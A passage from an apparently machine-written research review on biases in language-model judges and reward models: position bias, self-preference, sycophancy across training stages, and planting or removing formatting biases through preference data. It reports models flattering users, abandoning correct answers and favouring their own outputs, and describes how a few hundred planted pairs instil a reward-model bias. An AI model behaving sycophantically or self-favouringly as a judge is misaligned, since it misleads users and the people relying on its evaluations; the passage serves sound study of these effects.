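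Position encodings, which give the model information about token positions, often favour later text instead. The most popular kind, rotary position embedding (RoPE), tends to weaken attention between distant tokens. This favours the second answer, which is closer to the verdict. Wu and colleagues studied a simpler encoding with decay strength m and found that, in a network with t layers, influence peaks about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back. With 32 layers and m at 0.1, the peak is about 304 tokens back. Adding layers moves it towards the beginning of the prompt, and stronger decay moves it towards the end.

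Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item among eight. The match was equally likely to be in any position, but the networks still developed a position bias, and adding layers shifted that bias towards earlier items with every type of position encoding. In another experiment, the match was always first or last in the training data, and networks with position encodings did well at both ends and worse in the middle. The architecture can therefore produce a position bias from balanced data, and unbalanced data can change which positions the bias favours.

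Large models don't give all their weight to the first token, partly because each layer adds its result to a token's previous state instead of replacing it. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga et al., 2026) showed that these residual connections preserve the influence of recent text. Including them in the theory reduced the average discrepancy between its predictions and the influence measured in pretrained models from 0.62 to 0.09. The usual result is a U shape, with the most influence at the beginning and end of the prompt.

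*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found the same U shape in Qwen2 and GPT-2 networks with random weights, before any training, so preference training can't have caused it. But the paper measures how strongly each token affects the model's final state, and an answer with more influence doesn't necessarily win, because that influence could count against a bad answer.

### Removing the order from the calculation

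*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PINE, a method that changes how existing judges process the answers without retraining them. PINE lets the tokens in each answer attend to the whole of the other answer, while the words within each answer keep their usual order. It also reassigns the answers' positions. While the model is processing an answer, PINE treats that answer as the last one. For tokens that come after both answers, it places nearest the answer that gets more attention based on content alone. When both changes are applied in every layer, the judge provably gives the same verdict in either order.

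The table shows accuracy on the reasoning questions in RewardBench for six of the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested. The midpoint is the average of the first two columns.

| Judge | Right answer first | Right answer second | Midpoint | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 42.8% | 62.3% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
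| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |

Across all nine models, PINE scored an average of 7.1 points higher than random order on these questions. This probably overstates its benefit. Random order puts the right answer first about half the time, so it should score close to the midpoint, but several models scored well below the midpoint with random order. PINE's average gain over the midpoint is about 3.5 points. On RewardBench as a whole, PINE scored within two points of the midpoint for seven of the nine models.

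The proof behind PINE shows that the order of the answers can affect the verdict only through the mask and the position encodings. Training affects how a model uses its input, so the proof doesn't show that these two determine how large the bias is or which answer benefits. All the Qwen 1.5 models process text from left to right, but the 4B model did better when the correct answer came second and the 110B model did better when it came first. Larger models usually have more layers, which would favour the first answer in Wu and colleagues' theory. But they are also better judges, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of depth.

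Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments blocked attention between the two answers but kept the position encodings. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the reasoning questions fell from 80.3% to 43.7% when the right answer came first, and barely changed when it came second. Its lean towards the first answer had become a lean towards the second, as the theory predicts when only the encodings remain. Qwen 1.5 7B did not follow this pattern and still favoured the first answer, with 60.7% accuracy when the right answer came first and 44.1% when it came second.

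### A habit for close calls

The most detailed study of position bias in judges is *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025). It covers over 150,000 evaluations by 15 judges on MT-Bench and the software development benchmark DevBench.

Shi and colleagues used three metrics. Repetition stability is how often a judge gives its most common verdict when given the same prompt several times. Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. Preference fairness runs from −1, when the judge always picks the first answer, to +1, when it always picks the second. Most judges had a repetition stability above 0.85, so random variation can't explain most of their position bias.

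| Judge | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | +0.18 | 0.23 | +0.75 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.57 | +0.30 | 0.66 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |

The direction of the bias can change with the task. Gemini 1.0 Pro favoured the second answer on MT-Bench and very slightly favoured the first on DevBench. GPT-4o-mini shows a similar contrast. In *BayesJudge*, it judged pairs of summaries in both orders, and it picked whichever came second both times in 273 cases and whichever came first both times in only 27. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. A model's architecture is the same for every task, so architecture alone can't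 determine the direction. Nearly all current models use a causal mask, so architecture also can't easily explain why the size of the bias varied so widely in Norman and colleagues' audit.

Shi and colleagues also found that judges were less consistent when the two answers were closer in quality. A simple model shows why. Let q be the judge's evidence that the first answer is better, and b a constant push towards whichever answer comes first. The judge picks the first answer if q + b is above zero. Swapping the answers changes the sign of q but does not change b, so if q is smaller in size than b, the judge picks whichever answer comes first in both orders.

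Suppose b is 0.4 and one answer is better by 1 point. The total is 1.4 when that answer comes first and −0.6 when it comes second, so it wins both times. If it is better by only 0.2, the totals are 0.6 and 0.2, and whichever answer comes first wins. A modest push therefore decides close calls without affecting clear ones. This pattern is the same whether the push comes from the mask or from the 0.41 lead that a judge learns from unbalanced training pairs.

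Part of the finding follows from how Shi and colleagues measured quality. They used the models' win rates and counted each flipped pair as half a win for each side, so frequent flips make two models look more evenly matched. If 40% of pairs flip, the better model's win rate can't exceed 80%, however good its answers are. But they also cite an earlier study that compared answers by score and found more conflicting verdicts when the scores were close. The relationship is therefore probably real, though perhaps weaker than it appears in their results.

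Answer length had little effect on position bias. If weak links to distant text were the main cause, longer answers should have made the bias worse, because they put more text between the first answer and the verdict.

### Diffusion models as judges

Diffusion language models offer another way to test the causal-mask account. They fill in a whole block of text and refine it, and some can attend to text in both directions. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) compared three diffusion models with three ordinary models of similar ability. On 439 pairs, the diffusion judges kept their verdicts 3.4 percentage points more often when the order of the answers was swapped.

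That lead is weak evidence that the diffusion judges are less biased. When the judges received the same prompt twice, with the answers in the same order, the diffusion models kept their verdicts 7.0 points more often than the others. Their steadier verdicts after a swap could therefore come from lower random variation. Subtracting the changes that occur on repetition, as Lukassen and colleagues did, would leave the diffusion judges about 3.6 points more sensitive to order than the others.

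The study also can't isolate the mask's effect, as Casu and colleagues acknowledge. DiffusionGemma still reads its prompt through a causal mask, and LLaDA-2.1-flash applies one between blocks of text. The closest comparison is between DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 26B, the ordinary model Google built it from. Averaged over nine biases, including position bias, the two were almost equally robust (87.9% and 87.7%). Writing by diffusion does not by itself seem to make a judge much more robust, but a judge that reads both answers in both directions might still be less biased.

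### Where the biases sit inside a judge

Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for the parts of a judge that contribute to each bias. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, which attend to the text separately. Switching off the heads most responsible for position bias reduced it by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others.

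The same causal mask applies to every attention head in an ordinary judge, but a few heads account for much of the position bias. This suggests that training builds on the tendency the mask creates.

Length bias takes a different form from order bias. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction in the judges' activations that represents length, and removing it changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11 without changing the judges' agreement with people. The two biases can therefore be edited separately. This fits the view that they have different causes but doesn't prove it, because a single stage of training could produce both.

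### What swapping the order repairs

Scoring one answer at a time avoids the effect of answer order, but the order of the score options can still matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges using a rubric favour scores in particular positions in the list. Shuffling the options a few times and combining the results reduced the error for most models.

The usual remedy for pairwise judges is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results. This doubles the number of judgments, but each answer appears once in each position, so a constant bias towards one position cancels out. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that averaging raised agreement with human labels from 57.7% to 62.5% across eight benchmarks and 50 judges.

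Averaging over both orders doesn't correct other biases, and it can expose them. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better on the surface, averaging lowered agreement from 48.3% to 45.6%. Mukherjee and Sitaram attribute the drop to position bias having hidden some of the judges' length bias. Suppose position decides half of a judge's verdicts, and those are right half the time, while length leads the judge to the wrong answer in 60% of the rest. Overall accuracy is then 45%, and it falls to 40% without the position bias.

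Swapping can also discard information. In the example with a push of 0.4 and a true difference of 0.2, the judge picks a different answer in each order, and researchers usually record a tie. The better answer leads by 0.6 in one order and −0.2 in the other, so averaging the two leads would recover the true difference of 0.2. But many judges return only a verdict, so the size of the lead is lost.

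PINE may preserve more of this information because the judge takes each answer into account when reading the other. On the reasoning questions, it scored 73.4% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 69.0% for averaging over both orders. With Qwen 1.5 7B, the scores were 63.0% and 58.2%. But PINE requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can't use it on closed commercial judges. They can still record pairs whose verdict changes with the order separately from ties the judge declares, since the answers in those pairs may still differ in quality.

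## Are the biases already present before preference training?

Some of the biases are at least partly present before preference training. Base models already defer to claims in their prompts, and reward models inherit values that vary with the language model they start from. But most of the evidence comparing models before and after preference training concerns decisions, values or flattery rather than a judge's preference for long or heavily formatted answers. Judges are harder to compare because a base model may be unable to grade answers.

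### Biases that appear after tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested language models for three biases known from human psychology. The certainty effect leads people to choose a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. In the decoy effect, adding a clearly inferior third option makes one of the first two more attractive. Belief bias leads people to judge whether an argument is logically valid partly by how believable its conclusion is.

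Each test has a neutral version and a version designed to trigger the bias. The bias score is how often the model picks the target option in the triggering version minus how often it picks that option in the neutral version. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 is the maximum.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
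| GPT-3.5, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, also trained with RLHF | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| T5, base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5, instruction-tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

Most of the belief bias appeared with instruction tuning, before any preference training. The certainty effect rose sharply again in the model trained with RLHF, but OpenAI has not published exactly how its models differ, so RLHF may not explain the whole increase.

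The base models' low scores are also hard to interpret. Itzhak and colleagues let the tuned models write their answers, but for each base model they calculated which of several preset answers had the highest probability. In the decoy test, base GPT-3 nearly always chose the last option, whatever it was. The researchers used every ordering of the options, so a model with this habit would pick the target half the time when there were two options and a third of the time when there were three, giving a score of 1/3 − 1/2, or −0.17. GPT-3 scored −0.15 and −0.17 on the two versions of the test, so its scores probably reflect this habit and don't show whether decoys affect the model. The same habit would produce a score of exactly 0 on the certainty test.

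Base Mistral may have had a hidden certainty effect. When its prompt included a few examples of unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt, its score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's. The other base models' scores stayed low.

### When a base model can't grade

Spangher and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they compared base models with their tuned versions as judges. Each judge scored texts against 24 criteria in three tasks: academic papers submitted for review, public comments on proposed government rules, and short stories posted online. As a check, the researchers mixed in texts made of shuffled words. They required real texts to outscore the shuffled ones at least 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Gemma 3 12B produced these results:

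| Task | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 75% | 99.9% |
| Public comments | 47% | 81% |
| Short stories | 63% | 100% |

Base Gemma failed the check on every task. Base Llama 3.1 8B passed on two of the three tasks, but it gave only scores of 0 or 10, and its tuned version gave most texts the same score. Rewriting the instructions for each judge barely improved how well base Gemma's scores predicted the real outcomes, so a poor prompt was probably not the main problem.

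Spangher and colleagues conclude that the difference between a base model and its tuned version reflects both learning to judge and anything else the model learned from tuning. This can make an existing bias look new. Suppose a base model would choose the longer answer 70% of the time if it always followed the grading prompt. If it follows the prompt only 20% of the time and otherwise picks at random, it will choose the longer answer 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54% of the time. If tuning teaches it to follow the prompt 95% of the time, that share rises to 69%, although its preference has not changed.

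Reblitz-Richardson read the probabilities of the option letters, but this helps only partly. A model can put nearly all its probability on valid letters and still ignore the options, as base GPT-3 seems to have done in the decoy test. Researchers also need to check that a base judge can recognise an obviously bad answer.

### Swapping the tuning data

Another approach is to compare only tuned models, which can all follow the instructions. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether such models' biases depend more on their base model or on their tuning data. They used two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose usual tuned versions had opposite biases on some tests. They tuned each base model on its own usual dataset and on the other's. OLMo's usual dataset, Tulu-2, contains conversations with an assistant, while T5's, Flan,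 covers more than 1,000 language tasks.

The researchers repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which changed details such as the order of the training examples. They then measured 32 biases in every model, including anchoring, the framing effect and loss aversion. Each model's 32 scores define a point in a 32-dimensional space, where models with similar biases are close together. The models would group by tuning dataset if the tuning data mattered most, and by base model if pretraining did.

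The silhouette score measures how well a proposed grouping fits. For each model, let a be its average distance from the other models in its group and b its average distance from the models in the other group. Then:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average is near 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by tuning data gave 0.028, and random groups averaged 0.014. Only the grouping by base model was statistically significant.

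The base model therefore mattered more, but 0.104 is still a low score. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than models with different bases, with average distances of 1.183 and 1.327. The contrast was weaker when the researchers compared responses to individual scenarios instead of averaging them for each bias, with scores of 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for tuning data, both significant. Publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral also grouped mainly by base model.

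The experiment may understate how much tuning can affect bias. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The bias scores of the resulting models correlated only moderately with those of the original tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the effect of the base model is not purely an effect of pretraining.

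This study used only supervised tuning, so it doesn't show whether preference training would have changed the biases more. It also tested how models make decisions, not how they grade answers. Its results are compatible with those from 2023, because tuning might strengthen biases in general while the base model influences which ones become strongest.

### What reward models inherit

Reward models offer more direct evidence about judging because they score answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They asked 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked possible answers by reward.

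The Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words of agency, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words of communion, such as "love" and "family". The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. The same developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, yet one scored variations of "Love" highest and the other scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

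The same contrast appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words, even in versions that had only been pretrained. Preference training therefore can't have created it. This test also works on base models that can't grade, because it only requires them to predict the next word.

To compare two language models more fully, Christian and colleagues used the equation behind DPO. Given any two models, one can calculate the reward that would turn the first into the second:

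r(x, y) = β log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + c(x)

Here x is the request, y is an answer, and π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign to it. β is a positive number that sets the scale, and c(x) is the same for every answer to the request, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. An answer gets a high implicit reward if the second model is much more likely than the first to write it.

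For example, suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 5% of the time and "Love" 60% of the time, while Llama answers "Freedom" 40% of the time and "Love" 15% of the time. If β = 1 and c = 0, the reward that turns Gemma into Llama is ln(0.40/0.05) = 2.08 for "Freedom" and ln(0.15/0.60) = −1.39 for "Love".

The formula can give very high scores to answers that neither model would write. A word whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million gets a score of 6.9, more than three times the score for "Freedom". Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which gives "Freedom" a score of 0.47 and the rare word almost 0.

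They applied this measure to the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, covering about 85,500 tokens that both models use. "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest. A pair of asterisks, the Markdown code for bold text, had the lowest, which means Gemma was more likely than Llama to start its answer in bold. This difference in style may have come from training after pretraining, and it nearly disappeared in comparisons with larger Gemma models.

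### How much preference data can change

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the same two chat models, with identical preference data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start. It narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Gemma had moved towards words of agency and Llama towards words of communion.

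In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the amount of data mattered more than its source. It took about 100,000 pairs to reduce the difference, and a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after training on that many. A substantial gap also remained between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method preserves the base model's ability to write text, and it may also have preserved more of the base model's values.

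These experiments show that preference data don't fully overwrite what a reward model inherits from its base model. This could help explain why the reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, also built on Llama and Gemma, favoured padded and vague answers even though their training labels did not. But Christian and colleagues measured values in very short answers, not preferences for length or style, and changing a preference for longer answers might take much more or much less data.

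Comparing base models can reveal only the biases on which they differ. If Llama and Gemma had both learned from web text that longer answers are better, their reward models would share that bias, and comparing them would not reveal it. The same limitation applies to grouping models by their base, as Itzhak and colleagues did.

### Self-preference in base models

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that base models also show self-preference, even though they haven't had the preference training that teaches a model a particular style, which it may then reward. They had pairs of models answer the same instructions and then judge both sets of answers. They showed base models two worked examples first, and determined each verdict from the probabilities of the letters A and B, averaged over both orders of the answers.

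A judge that often picks its own answers may simply write better ones. Chen and colleagues therefore had three other models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, judge the same answers as a reference:

self-preference = judge's rate of choosing its own answers − reference judges' rate of choosing them

In a check on 100 instructions, the combined verdict of the reference judges agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. Measured against that verdict, base Llama 3.1 8B had a self-preference of 25.6 percentage points, and its chat version had 0.2. Chen and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists after pretraining and that later training does not necessarily make it worse.

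However, this measure can mistake poor judgement for self-preference. A judge that picks at random will choose its own answers about half the time. If the reference judges choose them only 25% of the time, the random judge will appear to have a self-preference of 25 points. The score for base Llama could therefore partly reflect weak grading. Results for different model sizes fit this explanation. When Qwen2.5 0.5B judged its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, it scored 41.7 points, about what random choices would produce for a model whose answers are rarely better, while Qwen2.5 14B scored only 2.1.

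Weak grading can therefore make a base model look free of certainty or length bias, but strongly biased towards its own answers.

A comparison between models of similar size is less affected by this problem. Chen and colleagues report self-preference scores of 10.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.1 points for Qwen2.5 7B when each judged its own answers against the other's. They attribute these scores to the chat versions, but then give those versions scores of 6.1 and 7.6, so the first pair probably belongs to the base models. If so, later training reduced Llama's self-preference and increased Qwen's, with little change on average.

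### Where self-preference may come from

Familiar style seems to cause part of the self-preference. In a comparison with the 70B version, base Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same lively style. Rewriting could also have made the answers more equal in quality, which would lower a weak judge's self-preference score.

Tuning two base models on the same conversations had a similar effect, reducing one model's score from 10.5 to 2.1 and the other's from 2.1 to 1.1. The tuning probably made the models write more alike, so each favoured its own text less. This fits the earlier finding that judges prefer text that is predictable to them. A base model's own writing is predictable to it, so it could favour that writing without any preference training.

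Training after pretraining can still change the bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's, and three were close to neutral. On the paper's scale, where positive scores mean self-preference, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.226, an earlier DeepSeek model 0.024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 −0.229. A general preference for familiar text can't by itself explain why nine judges favoured the other model's answers.

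Some self-preference may also depend on which model a judge identifies as. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models associated positive words with whichever model name they identified as their own. The preference also appeared when models evaluated job candidates, security software proposals and medical chatbots. Developers usually teach a model its name after pretraining, so this kind of self-preference probably develops after pretraining too. A judge can favour an answer by name only if it can identify who wrote it.

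### Flattery at each stage of training

Some open models have published checkpoints from every training stage, so researchers can separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues studied flattery, which they call sycophancy, in 13 checkpoints from five model lineages (*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, 2026). They gave the models multiple-choice questions, with or without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and measured the probability of each option letter.

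A model's lead is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the suggested one, and the push is how much the claim reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and the push is 1.5, so it switches. After tuning, the lead might be 3 and the push 2. The model now keeps its answer, even though the claim influences it more. Studies that count only changed answers can therefore be wrong about where flattery comes from.

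Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable person's. But base models largely kept their answers when the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, while every tuned checkpoint abandoned its answer more often. Some of these checkpoints had only instruction tuning, so this behaviour can also appear before preference training.

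Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured how often three open models gave flattering responses on three benchmarks. One tests whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, another whether it agrees with the user's opinions, and the third whether its advice protects the user's self-image.

| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
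|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Protecting self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
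| | Tulu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training increased flattery in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues emphasise that flattery after instruction tuning was always at least 92% of its level after preference training. This ratio sometimes understates the effect of preference training, because the base models already showed some flattery. For Tulu 3, agreement with opinions rose by 19.9 points from the base model, and 7.2 of those points, or 36%, came from preference training. On the self-image test, though, nearly all the increase had occurred by the end of instruction tuning.

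The base models often abandoned correct answers, which seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models largely keep theirs. The tests differ, since Yang and colleagues let the models write freely and used objections that included arguments and citations. Base models are also less reliable in conversation, so some of their changed answers may be ordinary mistakes.

None of this rules out an effect of preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases flattery when flattering answers are over-represented among the high-reward answers that the starting model writes. The effect of training would then depend on both the reward and the model's existing habits. Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three models' preference data, the chosen answers activated an internal direction linked to flattery more strongly than the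 rejected ones.

Preference training may also have influenced the earlier stage of instruction tuning. Stronger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers used in that stage. A model could therefore learn to flatter by imitating those answers, before its own preference training began.

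## What happens to the biases when the preference data are changed?

Experiments show that changing the preference data can give a reward model a strong bias or remove most of an existing one, but a commercial judge may have acquired the same bias in another way.

### Planting a preference for bold text and lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a reward model to favor formatting. They started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers, and deleted the pairs that contained bold text or lists. They then took formatted answers from several chat models, paired each with a copy stripped of its formatting, and added these pairs to the dataset with the formatted version marked as preferred. The two answers in each added pair differed only in formatting.

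They trained reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on different mixtures and tested them on 200 similar pairs per format.

| Training pairs | Chose bold | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| Formatted pairs deleted | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| Same, plus 0.14% planted pairs | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Same, plus 0.35% planted pairs | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| Same, plus 0.70% planted pairs | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| Ordinary pairs, nothing deleted or planted | 89.0% | 92.5% |

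In the planted rows, each column shows a separate reward model that saw planted pairs for that format only. A share of 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. So few pairs could have such a large effect partly because, after the deletion, every remaining pair that could teach the reward model about bold text favoured it. An ordinary dataset would also include pairs in which the bold answer lost, and these would counteract the 500.

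The last row is better evidence of where real biases come from, because nobody planted a bias in that data. Deleting the formatted pairs brought both preferences close to an even split, so this reward model needed those pairs to develop its bias. The deletion also removed 57% of the data and made the model less accurate, but the model still got 92% of RewardBench's ordinary chat questions right, so it wasn't simply guessing. Zhang and colleagues argue that some preference for bold survived the deletion. That may be chance, since the standard error is about 3.5 points and a second reward model, trained after what seems to be the same deletion, chose bold 49% of the time.

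The labels leaned only slightly towards bold text, which appeared in 3.2% of chosen answers and 2.6% of rejected ones in a common version of UltraFeedback. The starting model may also have contributed to the bias towards bold, since Llama 3 8B Instruct already used it in about 43% of its answers. Zephyr is a chat model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback from a different starting model, and its implicit reward was higher for the answer with bold only 37.5% of the time.

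### From the reward model to the chat model

Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model with both biases to train a language model and to select answers. Planted bold pairs made up 0.7% of the reward model's data, and planted list pairs made up 1.4%. When Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote one answer to each prompt, 42.8% of the answers contained bold text and 57.1% contained lists. When it wrote 256 answers to each prompt and the reward model picked the best, those shares rose to 51.9% and 64.4%.

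Training had a larger effect on a version of Llama 3 8B that had only been instruction-tuned. In one-round DPO, this model generated five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the answers with the highest and lowest reward-model scores for each prompt formed a training pair. In repeated DPO, the researchers split the prompts into three rounds and used new answers from the latest model in each. They also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

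| Training | Answers with bold | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| One-round DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Repeated DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Repetition matters because each round changes the answers that the reward model compares. If 0.4% of answers contain bold text, independently of one another, only about 2% of sets of five include such an answer. If 4.2% of answers contain it, about 19% of sets do, so the reward model has many more chances to reward bold text in the next round.

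The planted pairs may not explain all of this growth. Another group ran repeated DPO on the same starting model, with a different reward model and no planted pairs, and the resulting model still used bold text in 41.5% of answers. One-round DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct gives a cleaner comparison. Formatting increased even with the reward model that had seen no formatted pairs, but planting bold pairs increased bold text further. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether any of these chat models also favoured formatting as judges.

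### Giving the attractive style to the worse answer

Researchers can also try to remove a bias by building pairs in which the worse answer looks better, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for single features. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) made 8,504 such pairs for *OffsetBias*. For about a third of them, GPT-4 altered the question slightly and wrote a polished answer to the altered version. For the rest, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a convincing answer with a deliberate fault, such as a false fact or a missing part. The researchers discarded pairs that two existing judges both got right.

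They tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct as a judge twice, once on 268,000 ordinary preference pairs and once on those plus the new pairs. They also trained a reward model on the new pairs and some ordinary ones, then merged its weights with those of an existing reward model, FsfairX. The table shows accuracy on 80 test cases in which the wrong answer has some misleading appeal.

| Appeal of the wrong answer | Judge before tuning | Ordinary pairs | Ordinary and new pairs | Reward model before | Reward model after |
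|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 23.5% | 76.5% | 85.3% | 41.2% | 82.4% |
| Concrete detail | 53.6% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% | 92.9% |
| Invented content where the request is incomplete | 61.5% | 34.6% | 92.3% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| Familiar facts or phrases | 58.3% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 91.7% | 58.3% |
| All six types | 51.2% | 66.3% | 85.0% | 71.3% | 77.5% |

Ordinary preference pairs produced most of the improvement on length, which is surprising if such pairs cause length bias. Tuning may simply have made the judge better at noticing errors in long answers. Each type has only 12 to 17 cases, so the individual scores are rough.

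With the new pairs, the judge's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench rose from 73.7% to 77.9%. The reward model's overall RewardBench score rose from 85.8% to 89.8%, although its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 97.2%. Zhang and colleagues later tested the same reward model on formatting and found that its preference for bold had fallen from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists had risen from 68.5% to 84%. Park, Jwa and colleagues warn that their dataset is biased in the opposite direction and recommend using it only alongside other preference data.

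The new pairs also made the judge more consistent, as it kept 89.0% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, up from 79.5% with ordinary pairs alone. Showing the judge every training pair in both orders had a much smaller effect. Removing this step lowered consistency by 3.4 points on one benchmark, raised it by 3.2 on another and barely changed it on a third. These results fit the idea that position decides the verdict when two answers seem close in quality, since a judge that recognises errors more reliably should face fewer such cases.

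### Training against twelve biases

Zhou, Huang and colleagues targeted the biases in JudgeBiasBench more directly. They had GPT-4o write extra rejected answers for their training set, each combining a subtle error with a cue such as padding, a confident tone or a citation. For position bias, they changed the order of the answers instead. GPT-4o then reviewed the new examples and removed the 11.9% in which the original chosen answer no longer seemed best.

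They trained Qwen2.5 7B as a judge that writes out its verdict, starting with examples of GPT-4o's reasoning and continuing with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. They also trained reward models with a loss that compares the chosen answer with all the rejected answers at once:

−log [exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ))]

Here s₊ is the chosen answer's score, the sum covers the scores s₋ of the rejected answers, and τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences between scores. The loss falls when the reward model scores the chosen answer above both the ordinary rejected answer and those with added cues.

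The table compares training with and without the new examples. The first column of figures shows how often a cue overturned a correct verdict.

| Model and training data | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, pairs with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, ordinary data | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Judge, new examples added | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Reward model, ordinary data | 30.4% | 74.3% | 58.4% |
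| Reward model, new examples added | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |

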